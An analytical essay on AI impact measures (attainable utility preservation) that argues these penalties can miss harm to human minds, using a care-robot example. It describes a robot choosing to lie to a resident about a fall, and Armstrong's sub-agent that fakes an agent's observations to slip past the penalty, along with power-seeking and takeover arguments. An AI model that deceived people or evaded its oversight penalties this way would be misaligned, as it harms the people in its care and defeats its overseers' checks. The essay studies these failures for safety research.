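Take two states $s$ and $t$ with the same description. Both start with a value of zero. Suppose that after $k$ rounds, the value $V_k$ of a state depends only on its description. The sum in the next update then depends only on the chance of each next description, and those chances are the same from $s$ as from $t$. The rewards also match, so the two states have the same value after round $k+1$. By induction, they have the same value after every round. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the values converge to the true attainable utility, $V_i$, which therefore also depends only on the description.

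The penalty compares

$$Q_i(s,a)=R_i(\phi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')$$

with the same expression for the no-op. An action that changes only what $\phi$ omits gives the same chances of each next description as the no-op does, and $V_i$ depends on nothing else. The two Q-values are therefore equal for every auxiliary goal, and the penalty is zero. Waiting several steps before making the comparison does not help, because a run of no-ops keeps the chances equal too.

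The derivation holds for any number of auxiliary goals, however designers choose them. The penalty would still be zero with thirty random goals or with one goal for every possible description.

The map in the proof does not have to be the agent's own $\phi$, so the same reasoning gives a formal test for harms that the agent represents but the penalty does not count. Suppose the robot's model also tracks the resident's confusion, but no auxiliary goal refers to it. The description without the confusion variable is a bisimulation if the remaining variables still determine every auxiliary reward and her confusion does not affect how those variables change. In that case, an action that changes only her confusion has zero penalty.

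An action can fail this test and still have no penalty, because only a difference in Q-values produces one. In their 2006 work on state abstraction, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman called a grouping of states by their optimal Q-values *Q\*-irrelevance*. This grouping can merge states that a bisimulation has to keep apart.

Any difference in the chances of any later description breaks bisimulation, but a slight difference may produce only a slight penalty. Suppose that a resident with impaired judgement leaves her walking frame in the robot's path on one crossing in a hundred, which delays the robot by one step. Contradicting her then has a penalty of about 0.008, less than a two-hundredth of the penalty for crossing the room. This penalty measures the inconvenience of the walking frame, so it would be the same whether she had lost her judgement entirely or become slightly absent-minded,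 as long as she left the frame in the way equally often.

### The penalty the agent computes

So far the Q-values have come from the real chances $P$, which give what could be called the *true penalty*. An agent does not have access to these. It plans with its own model, $\hat P(x'\mid x,a)$, which predicts the next description from the present one, and so it acts on a *computed penalty*:

$$\hat p(x,a)=\sum_i\big|\hat Q_i(x,a)-\hat Q_i(x,\varnothing)\big|.$$

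If the model predicts the same next descriptions after an action as after a no-op, the computed penalty is zero. This is true whether or not $\phi$ is a bisimulation, because the agent calculates values only for descriptions.

Suppose the resident, once her judgement fails, leaves her walking frame across the robot's path and never moves it. The robot can no longer reach the dock, so the dock goal's Q-value is 0 after a contradiction, compared with 8.1 after silence. The true penalty is therefore 8.1, more than four times the penalty for crossing the room. But the robot's model predicts that after either action the robot will be beside the chair with a clear path to the dock, so the computed penalty is still zero.

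This weakens the reply that harm to people always eventually affects the agent. Even if it does, the agent also has to predict that effect and attribute it to the right action. The fourth premise, that situations with the same description have the same prospects, is needed only for the true penalty. For the computed penalty, it is enough that the agent plans with a model whose descriptions omit the harm.

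Experience would not necessarily correct the error. After running into a few walking frames, the robot would revise its model, but if the model keeps only the robot's position, it can learn only how often frames block the way on average. It would then predict the same chance of a blocked path whether the robot had contradicted her or stayed silent. Standard Q-learning, which learns values by trial and error without a model, has the same problem. It scores an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next description, which here is "beside the chair" in both cases. To learn that contradicting her affects how often frames block the way, the robot would have to remember that it had contradicted her.

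When the penalty misses a change to a mind, it can also affect which method an agent chooses. Suppose the floor is wet, and the robot's task is to keep the resident in her chair until it dries. The robot can roll a heavy table in front of her, or it can falsely tell her that she fell yesterday and has forgotten. She stays put for equally long either way, so both options incur the same penalty for that. The table also gets in the robot's way, which adds a scaled penalty of 0.3, while the lie adds nothing more. If the task reward is 1 for the table and 0.9 for the lie, the robot uses the table when $\lambda$ is below 1/3 and lies when it is above. At the 2019 default of 0.67, the table scores 0.80 and the lie 0.90, before the shared penalty is subtracted. Designers would normally raise $\lambda$ to make an agent more careful, but here raising it past 1/3 makes the robot undermine the resident's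 memory instead of moving the table.

### Goals over everything the agent observes

One way out is to reject the second premise, that every auxiliary goal is a function of the agent's descriptions. Turner's original proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), has no states at all. It uses *histories*, the sequences $a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots$ of the agent's actions and observations. A utility function $u$ gives any stretch of history a score between 0 and 1, and the auxiliary goals are all such functions that a computer program could calculate. The penalty is

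$$\sum_u 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\big|\mathbb{E}[Q_u(\text{inaction})]-\mathbb{E}[Q_u(\text{action})]\big|,$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the length of the function's description in bits, so simpler goals count for more. To set the scale, the agent works out the penalty for telling a small device to make one paperclip. It then gets a budget of $N$ times that amount. Since the task's own utility cannot exceed 1, the agent never takes an action that would use up more than the whole budget.

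Turner listed independence from any particular ontology as one of the measure's properties. The claim has some merit, because the goals apply to the history before any software has discarded information from it. If the resident keeps repeating a question, the recording is part of that history, and some computable function of the history counts the repeats.

However, the agent still needs a model to predict future observations. If the model predicts the same observations after a contradiction as after silence, whatever the agent does next, then the agent will miss any difference in the resident's behaviour when it evaluates goals over histories. It now matters whether the predictor, rather than the state description, captures such distinctions.

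Turner also proved a theorem he called "no free attainable utility". If an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. Any action that helps with the task would then incur some penalty. Turner reasons that the action must make some high-scoring observation more likely, and that other goals must give that observation a high score too.

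A commenter objected that "high-scoring" has no clear definition here, and that an action can make both a good observation and a bad one more likely, so the second effect could cancel the first. The same commenter offered a simpler proof, which uses a utility function that gives 1 to any history beginning with the action and 0 to any history beginning with the no-op. Its attainable value is 1 after the action and 0 after the no-op, so the action always changes it.

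This repairs the theorem but also shows how weak it is, because the new proof works for every action other than the no-op, whether or not the action affects the world. Contradicting the resident and blinking an indicator light both have a positive penalty, since a utility function can reward either action by name. Turner expected the paperclip scaling to correct for this fixed penalty on doing anything at all, since making a paperclip incurs it too. So if the agent predicts no difference in what it will observe, contradicting the resident uses at most about as much of the budget as making a paperclip. Turner's long-term version of the penalty calculates attainable utilities only after the agent has finished its plan and waited, which mostly leaves the action's name out of the calculation, so the harm again adds nothing to the penalty.

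The outcome is better if the agent does predict that the resident will repeat herself, but the penalty may still not be proportionate to the harm. A function that judges her memory from raw sound needs a long program. If the shortest such program is 1,000 bits long, the function's weight is $2^{-1000}$, and it cannot add more than that to the penalty. Turner accepted that most of the weight does not fall on complex goals that matter to people, but he suspected that the penalty would work anyway because it would capture changes in the agent's power.

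Measuring what is *attainable* can also miss the loss of a memory. Suppose an auxiliary goal rewards hearing the resident describe last week correctly. After she has lost the memory, a robot that can play a recording of her into its own microphone can still achieve this goal. Feeding oneself rewarding observations in this way is called *wireheading*, and Turner expected an agent's attainable utilities to depend largely on its ability to do it. The robot's ability to play recordings has little to do with whether the resident remembers last week.

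Another commenter made a similar point with an online game of Go. The agent's goal is to beat a friend named Rohin. It secretly replaces him with a simple bot but leaves his name on the screen. It can no longer beat Rohin, but it can still produce a sequence of screens in which "Rohin" loses. Turner replied that this goal never included a check on who the opponent was, with or without the swap, and that a goal with a proper check would change in value. The commenter answered that the username could serve as the check, and that the agent's action had made it unreliable. This is a misread harm in which the unreliable signal is a username instead of a person's rating of her own memory.

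### Armstrong's symmetry argument

In September 2018, Stuart Armstrong turned this weakness into a more general argument. He imagined an agent with two extra actions available on its first turn. The first, $a_{\text{null}}$, does nothing and differs from the no-op only in name. The second, $a_{\text{sub}}$, creates a powerful sub-agent that transforms the world in pursuit of the agent's goal, while keeping the agent's own observations exactly as they would have been otherwise.

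Now take any utility function $u$ and define a mirror image, $\sigma(u)$, which treats a history starting with $a_{\text{sub}}$ as $u$ treats the same history starting with $a_{\text{null}}$, and vice versa. All future observations have the same probabilities after both actions, so

$$Q_u(a_{\text{sub}})=Q_{\sigma(u)}(a_{\text{null}}).$$

The two functions also agree about the no-op. The mirror image of $u$ therefore adds the same amount to the penalty for doing nothing as $u$ adds to the penalty for creating the sub-agent, apart from a difference in weight. That difference is limited because swapping two names takes only a short extra instruction. If the instruction takes $c$ bits, the two total penalties are within a factor of $2^c$ of each other. So an action that transforms the world has roughly the same penalty as one that leaves it alone.

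The argument also applies to the care robot, with contradicting the resident as $a_{\text{sub}}$ and blinking the light as $a_{\text{null}}$. If the robot predicts the same observations after both, the penalties are again roughly equal. This requires only a predictor that does not connect what the robot says to the resident with how she later behaves, whereas Armstrong's example requires a sub-agent that can fake the agent's observations indefinitely.

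A natural fix is to define auxiliary goals over people's behaviour instead of over what the agent observes. Armstrong also gave a counterexample to this, in which the agent's default is to switch off its observations for an hour. Its alternative is to release a sub-agent that kills everyone, replaces them with robots that behave just as the people would have, and then pursues the agent's goal. Utilities defined over human behaviour have the same values in both cases.

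Such a plan might avoid the penalty even though it consumes resources. Armstrong argued that the sub-agent could store energy that would otherwise go to waste, or that the robots might be more efficient than the people they replaced. This is far-fetched as a forecast, but it shows that even a complete set of goals about behaviour would not protect the people themselves. Such a set could still protect the resident much better, because her impaired judgement would eventually show in what she does.

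Armstrong thought the penalty would work if its utilities directly measured important changes in the world. But somebody would then have to choose a thorough set of variables, which was already the idea behind his "twenty billion questions" proposal. Choosing them would mean giving up Turner's hope of defining impact purely from the form of actions and observations.

Armstrong also described the opposite error, in which an action that changes almost nothing is penalised heavily. Suppose an action switches on a device that scrambles the agent's later commands according to a rule the agent knows. The agent can still do anything it could do before by choosing a different command. Yet the penalty is typically huge, because the device turns a "do nothing" command into a different one. Turner objected that the device really does interfere with the agent's ability to follow its no-op plan. Armstrong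 accepted that this error probably would not lead to bad behaviour, but took it as a sign that the measure was tracking something slightly different from impact.

### Intent verification

Turner had anticipated agents that forge their own observations, and he proposed *intent verification* to address them. An agent that honestly pursues its goal should take only steps that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Any other step looks like an attempt to get around the penalty, so it adds a penalty of 1.01. Since the goal is worth at most 1, the agent never takes such a step. Building a device that feeds the agent false observations would involve many such steps.

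This version requires the designers to break actions into small pieces. For coarser actions, Turner suggested comparing just two options, doing nothing and the action that best serves the agent's goal. Taking over the world directly is more efficient than also maintaining an elaborate deception, so this rule excludes the deceptive takeover. The ordinary penalty then excludes the direct one. Turner did not think it made much sense to use actions this coarse.

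Armstrong answered that the rule would also exclude genuine caution. Almost any considerate way of doing a task includes steps that do not help complete it, such as steering around a baby on the kitchen floor when the goal is to make coffee. If designers break actions down finely enough, every policy except the most ruthless one contains steps that set the goal back. The rule then cannot distinguish an agent that accepts a lower score to limit its impact from one that does so to disguise its impact.

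Turner replied that a suboptimal step can still be better than doing nothing. Making one paperclip is better than making none, and an agent that crushes the baby might get switched off. Armstrong pointed out that if crushing the baby leads to shutdown, avoiding the baby is the best action, so the example does not show that the rule tolerates caution. He then imagined a paperclip machine that asks the agent whether it is sure it wants no more paperclips. Answering "yes" is a low-impact choice that does nothing for the goal. A machine could also ask the agent to confirm that it does not want help evading the penalty, and the agent would give the same answer. Turner said it was an open question how far gentle, low-impact plans could pass his test.

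The rule can also make an agent wait for no good reason. If the agent knows for certain that a plan will work equally well later, starting now does not improve its prospects, so it has to wait until the last possible moment. Turner agreed that this would happen in a fully predictable environment, though he did not expect such situations to be common.

Even if intent verification worked perfectly against Armstrong's sub-agent, it would not protect the resident. The robot contradicts her to end an argument and keep its round on schedule, so the step improves its prospects for its own goal and passes the test. Side effects usually come with steps that do help the task. A pause in which the robot lets her look through her diary and work out for herself whether she has had her tablets might fail the test. If the pause brings the robot no closer to finishing its round than doing nothing would,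 it gets a penalty of 1.01.

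## Would a capable agent's world model leave minds out?

The care robot misses the harm because its model represents only the robot's own position. That is a very poor model, and a more capable robot might well track the resident's judgement, if only to predict her better. But what a model contains also depends on the goals its designers trained it for, and on whether they wanted it to model people at all. Even a model that tracks her judgement helps an impact measure only if someone can find the part that represents it and define an auxiliary goal on that part.

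### Goals with nothing to refer to

People care about memory, trust and pain, while an agent's model contains whatever variables its designers chose or its training produced. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the two don't correspond. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a related case, in which an agent replaces its model but keeps its old goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not distinct objects, the goal is no longer clearly defined. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

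De Blanc proposed translating the goal. If $U$ scores the states of the old model, and $\tau$ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one (or to a probabilistic mixture of them), then $U(\tau(x))$ scores each new state $x$. A computer search looks for the map under which each model best reproduces the other's predictions about what actions do and what the agent senses. He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor, and which first believes the corridor has four squares and then learns it has five. The search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between two old squares. The translated goal gave 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as intended.

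This works because both models have a right end. Suppose instead that the designers write the goal "her judgement is intact" in terms of the four real states of the nursing home, while the robot's model has only "chair" and "dock". Any map must send "chair" to one fixed mixture of "chair, intact" and "chair, impaired". If the mixture is 60% intact, the translated goal is worth 0.6 both before and after the robot contradicts the resident. The translated goal is well defined, but it adds nothing to the penalty.

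De Blanc noted that designers could avoid the crisis by defining goals over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He found this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and inputs are only a proxy for those changes. Turner's 2018 penalty, which scores histories of observations, has the same drawback.

In a comment under TurnTrout's 2019 post, John Wentworth describes an agent with a utility function as maximising $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where $X$ stands for variables in the agent's own model. His example is someone who cares how happy the ghosts are, when nothing in the world corresponds to $X$. The care robot has the reverse problem, because the resident's judgement exists but the robot's model has no variable for it.

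Turner accepted Wentworth's point and wrote that the formal definitions were not good enough to use as an explicit objective. He said AUP tries to avoid this problem by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people, so that nobody has to define what people want.

### Turner's case for ignoring the ontology

Turner once listed being representation-agnostic as a requirement for an impact measure (TurnTrout). Two agents that describe the world differently but act the same way should calculate roughly the same impact. He no longer endorses that list, but he goes further in a later post on his site, where he asks whether the agent's ontology has to be reasonable and answers, "Who cares." He reasons that an AUP agent considers its own abilities instead of trying to regulate its complicated effects on the outside world.

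He was describing an idealised AUP that penalises changes in the agent's power. It rests on his conjecture that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give the agent a reason to seek power. The argument is fairly convincing for penalising changes in power, because a robot that builds a thousand copies of itself can achieve more under almost any description detailed enough for the robot to plan the copies.

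Turner also appeals to intuition, asking the reader to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. The bonus would feel just as important, because learning about quarks does not usually change what a person can achieve. However, the person's model includes money whether or not they know about quarks. Turner concedes that an ontology must let you represent what you care about, and the person's ontology already does. In the nursing home, the resident cares about her judgement, but the robot calculates the penalty. The penalty can respond to her loss of judgement as such only if the robot's ontology can represent her judgement too.

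Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised a version of this problem with Turner. A room full of air can be described by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule. People would want side effects measured in temperature and pressure, so designers seem to need roughly the right space of auxiliary goals before they draw any at random. Turner answered that he would use neither description. A useful task reward already divides the world into objects and features, and auxiliary goals in the same format should generally work well. Filan then asked whether the part of human values that AUP needs is knowing which kind of variable its goals should refer to. Turner agreed, at least for modest uses where the worry is that the agent will break things. For an extremely powerful agent, he thought the larger danger was that it would take power from people.

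Auxiliary goals that copy the format of the task reward work for vases but could easily leave out minds. If the care robot earns reward for delivering tablets, goals in the same format will concern tablets, trolleys and doors. The impact measure would then not score the resident's judgement, even if the robot modelled it in detail. If the robot earns reward from her satisfaction ratings, the auxiliary goals will concern ratings, which she may keep giving after she has lost the ability to judge the robot's work.

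### Models that drop what reward does not depend on

Some training methods discard such details on purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should not spend it on predicting everything. They called two models *value equivalent*, for a set of policies $\Pi$ (rules for choosing actions) and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ (scores for states), if

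$$\mathcal T_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V.$$

Here $\mathcal T_\pi$ is one Bellman update under policy $\pi$, computed with one model, and $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is the same update computed with the other. An agent that plans only with these policies and functions gets the same results with either model.

Suppose $\mathcal V$ contains the attainable utilities of the care robot's two auxiliary goals, being on the dock and being beside the chair. Both utilities depend only on where the robot is, so any model that predicts its position correctly is value equivalent to the real nursing home. The robot will make the same plans whether the model predicts that contradicting the resident ruins her judgement, improves it or leaves it unchanged.

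Adding more goals does not necessarily help. Grimm and colleagues proved that a function adds no new constraint if it is a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal V$. With two possible positions, every function of position is a weighted sum of the same two, so thirty random goals about position constrain the model no more than two do. Suppose there are $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions. With $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the remaining freedom in the model's transition probabilities has a dimension of at most

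$$|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big).$$

The nursing home has four states and three actions. With three policies, one for each action, the bound is 24 for two functions and 0 for four. A bound of 0 leaves only the true model, but four independent functions must include some that depend on the resident's judgement.

Suppose designers train the robot's model only to get the task reward and the auxiliary goals right. If none of these depends on her judgement, the harm is unscored. It may also become unrepresented, because nothing in the training objective requires the model to keep the variable. Adding a goal about her judgement later would not fix the penalty until the designers retrained the model.

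In tests on small control problems, models that Grimm and colleagues trained this way led to better policies than models trained to predict every transition, especially when the models had little capacity. One feature of the approach, according to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), is that it can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still takes the broader view, describing a model as capturing selected properties relevant to its purpose and not every detail of reality.

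Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model for planning, as an instance of value equivalence. They also suggest that it trains on enough policies and functions to nearly cover what planning in complex environments requires. So the principle predicts that a model will leave out minds only when nothing in its training depends on them. If a recommender system earns reward when people keep watching, its training favours representing whatever makes them keep watching, but not a loss of judgement that leaves their viewing unchanged.

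### Agents built without models of people

Other researchers have proposed leaving people out of the model for safety. In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an agent that would understand objects and technology very well but could model minds only in ways its designers had approved. One motive is to keep a detailed simulation of a person from becoming conscious. Another, according to Arbital, is to make it harder for the AI to manipulate its users. Yudkowsky thought such an agent could still do some very important work, though most of the other problems of building a safe AI would remain.

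Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for wider caution in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urging researchers to prioritise approaches that work well without human models, as MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reports. They use "human models" for anything an AI learns about human values, thinking or behaviour, including models learned from people's approval. An AI that knows little about people would have to learn much more before it could trick them. But people may not be able to oversee such an AI's reasoning closely, because close oversight would probably teach it about its overseers.

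Combining this design with AUP has another drawback. An agent with no model of minds is less likely to harm one deliberately, but it cannot predict when it is about to harm one by accident, so the computed penalty for that harm is zero. Much would also depend on which models the designers approve. They might well approve a simple rule such as "people who hear that they fell yesterday stay in their chairs", since it mentions no mental states. But that rule is enough for the robot to choose to lie to the resident about a fall to keep them seated while the floor dries.

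### The general-agents theorem

The strongest theoretical reason to expect capable agents to have rich models is a proof by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to have one. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices alone.

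The method offers the agent bets. Suppose contradicting the resident impairs her judgement with unknown probability $P$, and her judgement recovers overnight. The robot's goal is to contradict her on 100 days when her judgement is intact and meet one of two targets. It can start with one action and aim for at most $k$ of those contradictions to impair her judgement, or start with a different action and aim for more than $k$. A competent robot chooses the more likely option. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches about 30, then $P$ is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

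If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is never less than $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in each recovered probability is at most

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.3$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, the error is at most 0.07. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a model with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

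The bound is much less useful for rare effects. If contradicting the resident impairs her judgement one time in a hundred, the same $n$ and $\delta$ allow an error of 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability being estimated. So the agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating the harm as impossible. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of each action does not need to learn a world model.

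Two of the theorem's assumptions matter even more for harms to minds. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other. In the original nursing home, a single contradiction permanently impairs the resident's judgement, so the robot cannot restore it and repeat the trial. The theorem therefore does not cover permanent losses, which are among the main harms that impact measures are meant to prevent.

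The other assumption is that the agent is competent at goals about all the states. If the states include her judgement, the theorem assumes that the robot can already make it "impaired" or "intact" on request, and it follows that the robot knows how to do so. If the robot only ever pursues goals about its own position, and her judgement does not affect its movements, the same proof recovers only a model of positions. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but someone's memory is hidden from it. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables it cannot observe.

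*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and observe the state only partly. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof still refer to the real states, and the agent has to know the real probabilities to choose the better bet. The agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that the result fails when the goals refer to observations instead. An agent that observes nothing useful can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

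Designers mostly compute rewards from things they can record, such as clicks, ratings and sensor readings, so Cifuentes's exception is the more realistic case. A capable agent would still have a reason to model minds, because a person's memory and judgement affect what she will say and do later. How much of a mind the agent has to learn depends on how much of it shows in the observations its goals refer to. A resident's repeated questions would be relevant to many such goals, but her private loss of a holiday memory might be relevant to none.

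### Would the agent's concepts match ours?

An agent could predict people extremely well and still have no variable that means "judgement". Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations, such as two parts of a gas, but may explain them through different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

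- *Mediation*: once you know the latent, one observation tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the latent from either observation alone.

Temperature is their standard example. You can measure the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk give you almost no information about a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if your latent is natural, it is a function of the other agent's latent, provided that latent also accounts for all the dependence between the observations. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Both results also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

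This answers Filan's question better than copying the format of the task reward does. An agent that accurately models distant parts of a gas has to represent temperature in some form, even if it also tracks molecules.

It is harder to say which facts about a mind would qualify as natural latents. A resident's severe, lasting confusion might nearly satisfy redundancy, because a few minutes of conversation on either Monday or Thursday would reveal it. Mediation is more doubtful, because the two conversations also share her accent, her interests and her opinion of the food. A larger latent that covered all of these might do better, but designers would then have to find her judgement inside it. A single forgotten holiday fails redundancy, because most conversations don't mention it. Wentworth and Lorell stress that natural latents do not always exist, so their theorem gives some hope for broad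 impairments and very little for narrow ones.

### What language models encode about their users

Language models learn to predict human writing, so representing people is more useful to them than to a cleaning robot. Researchers usually look for such representations with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they train to predict some property from the model's internal activations.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 13 attributes of users, including gender, education, truth-seeking intent and trust in AI. They gave a model a conversation and recorded its answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, training the compression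 until the copy gave similar answers.

On natural conversations, probes on the full activations predicted the model's answers with a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.72. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.) Probes on the 128 numbers did almost as well, at 0.66 to 0.68. Probes trained on artificial prompts, in which users openly described themselves, scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. High scores on tests with explicit cues are therefore poor evidence of how well a probe will work in ordinary use.

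These representations also affect what the models do. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers changed the model's answer about the user in the chosen direction 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. The edits were not very precise, since answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. Changing the intent a model had inferred also changed whether it refused a harmful request, even when the wording of the request stayed the same.

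Other results are weaker. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used probes to predict users' actual demographics from real conversations. The probes beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers, and for one model and dataset they failed to beat them on education. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced a chain of individual neurons from a user's stated hobbies, such as lifting heavy weights, to the model's guess about the user's gender. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe predicted the gender of the name at the end of a message with an accuracy of 0.717, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. The name had no effect on the model's output, however, so a model can encode information about a user without using it.

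A high probe score may also say more about the text than about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a *floor*, the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and a *ceiling*, the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is how much of the gap between them the probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

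Garg applied this approach to four influential studies that had probed language models, one of them for the demographics of the models' users. Some of the studies' claims held up against a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others. When the floor is close to the ceiling, a high score is almost no evidence that the model inferred anything further. It is not evidence against a user model either, because a language model that represented its users very well would get the same score.

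Garg's objection matters less for an impact measure than it might seem. If the resident's confusion shows in the wording of her messages, an agent that keeps the transcript treats the situations before and after as different, even if it has no concept of confusion. Such an agent is unlikely to merge states in the crude way that made the care robot fail.

The penalty requires a prediction that one reply will leave her more confused than another. None of these studies tested for such a prediction. They measured what a model encodes about a user after reading a conversation, mostly fairly stable traits such as gender, education and attitudes to AI, rather than whether someone is frightened today or can still remember last week. Holmov and colleagues also point out that their probes recover what the model infers about the user, which may be wrong. If a model inferred from fluent messages that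 a woman who has lost a year of memories was clear-headed, an agent whose goal relied on that inference would misjudge the harm.

### Which failures remain for which agents

An agent's world model is most likely to leave out harm to minds if the agent is narrow or if its designers left out people on purpose. A general-purpose agent built on a language model is much less likely to leave out this harm, at least when the harm shows in conversation. For that kind of agent, the weak point of an impact measure is the choice of auxiliary goals.

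| Agent | Most likely failure | What the designers could change |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a model trained only on its task reward | Unrepresented | Train the model on goals that depend on people's minds |
| Agent built without models of people | Unrepresented | Approve richer models of people, at some risk of manipulation |
| Recommender system that earns reward from clicks or ratings | Unscored, or misread if the goals use clicks or ratings | Add goals that use independent evidence |
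| Language-model agent | Unscored, or misread if the goals rely on its inferences about users | Add goals about users and check its inferences |

Any of these agents can also miss a harm because it doesn't observe the effects. A language-model agent that talks to the resident for ten minutes a week will learn little about her memory, however well it models people in general. Its general knowledge might still let it predict that constant contradiction wears down someone's confidence. Even with that prediction, which the care robot lacked, the penalty would stay at zero unless the loss of confidence changed how well the agent could achieve one of its auxiliary goals.

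## Does weakened human opposition reveal the harm?

A person who loses confidence in her own judgement may stop objecting to what an agent does. The agent can then achieve more than before, and AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses. A harm that the world model leaves out could therefore still affect the penalty by increasing the agent's power. This *indirect signal* is the main reply to the argument that harm to minds can go unpenalised. The reply is attractive because designers would not have to describe memory or judgement to the agent.

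The reply usually comes with the claim that agents harm people mainly to gain power. If that is true, harms that leave the agent's power unchanged should be rare, because the agent has no reason to cause them.

### Why an agent would want power

Turner argued for the claim about motive in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. The conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike does this to almost everyone, whatever they want, so he calls it an *objective* catastrophe. He thinks people who keep control over the future can usually still do well, and that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control only if doing so helps it achieve its own goal. An "evil" agent that valued harm for its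 own sake would be an exception.

Two agents can compete for power even if neither cares what happens to the other. Turner imagines Ogre and Giant, who each earn reward for their own power. Ogre needs resources for most things it might want to do, and Giant holds on to those resources to protect its own power, so Ogre gains by dethroning Giant.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner suggested that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal. If so, almost any auxiliary goal should become easier to achieve when the agent gains power, and the content of the auxiliary goals may hardly matter. In the extreme case, one goal would be enough, such as a reward for every step on which the agent is still running. A care robot that nobody objects to can make more deliveries, spend longer on its dock and probably stay in service longer, so an auxiliary goal based on any of these would reflect the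 change.

In 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it was true, he gave an 85% chance that an agent which perfectly followed the idea behind AUP would not cause a catastrophe. The chance of both is about 60%, which is fairly confident given that the conjecture was unproven. Turner acknowledged that the related theorems about power-seeking cover only optimal behaviour in environments the agent can observe completely. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems, including a theorem by Turner and colleagues.

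Even if the conjecture is true, an agent without a desire for power is not necessarily safe. A commenter compared the conjecture to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, which is true, although people with oxygen would tend to die there too. The conjecture is also about catastrophes, and one resident's loss of judgement is not a catastrophe on that scale. An agent with no reason to ruin humanity's prospects might still have many small reasons to mislead a resident.

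### How much the care robot gains

Suppose the robot is due to clear the resident's tray at noon, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 if the robot succeeds. The resident objects and keeps the tray with probability 0.4 if her judgement is intact, and never objects if it is impaired. A nurse is about to come in and will stay until after noon, so this is the robot's last chance to contradict the resident.

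After staying silent, the robot can achieve the goal with probability 0.6. After contradicting her, it can achieve the goal with certainty. The penalty is therefore

$$|1.0-0.6|=0.4.$$

Dividing by the attainable utility under the no-op gives a scaled penalty of 0.67. At the 2019 default of $\lambda=0.67$, contradicting her lowers the robot's reward by about 0.45, far more than the 0.01 it would gain by ending an argument, so the robot stays silent.

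The model could produce this result without a variable for her judgement if it had learned that residents object less often after a contradiction, even without representing why. The indirect signal's main strength is that a robot might learn this pattern from experience even though its designers never thought about memory or confidence.

More generally, if the resident blocks the goal with probability $q$ after the no-op and $q'$ after the action, the penalty is $|q-q'|$. It is zero if she never objected, because the robot succeeds with certainty either way. It is also zero if the model has learned only an average, as with the walking frames. If the model predicts that residents object 20% of the time whatever the robot does, the attainable utility is 0.8 after both the no-op and the action.

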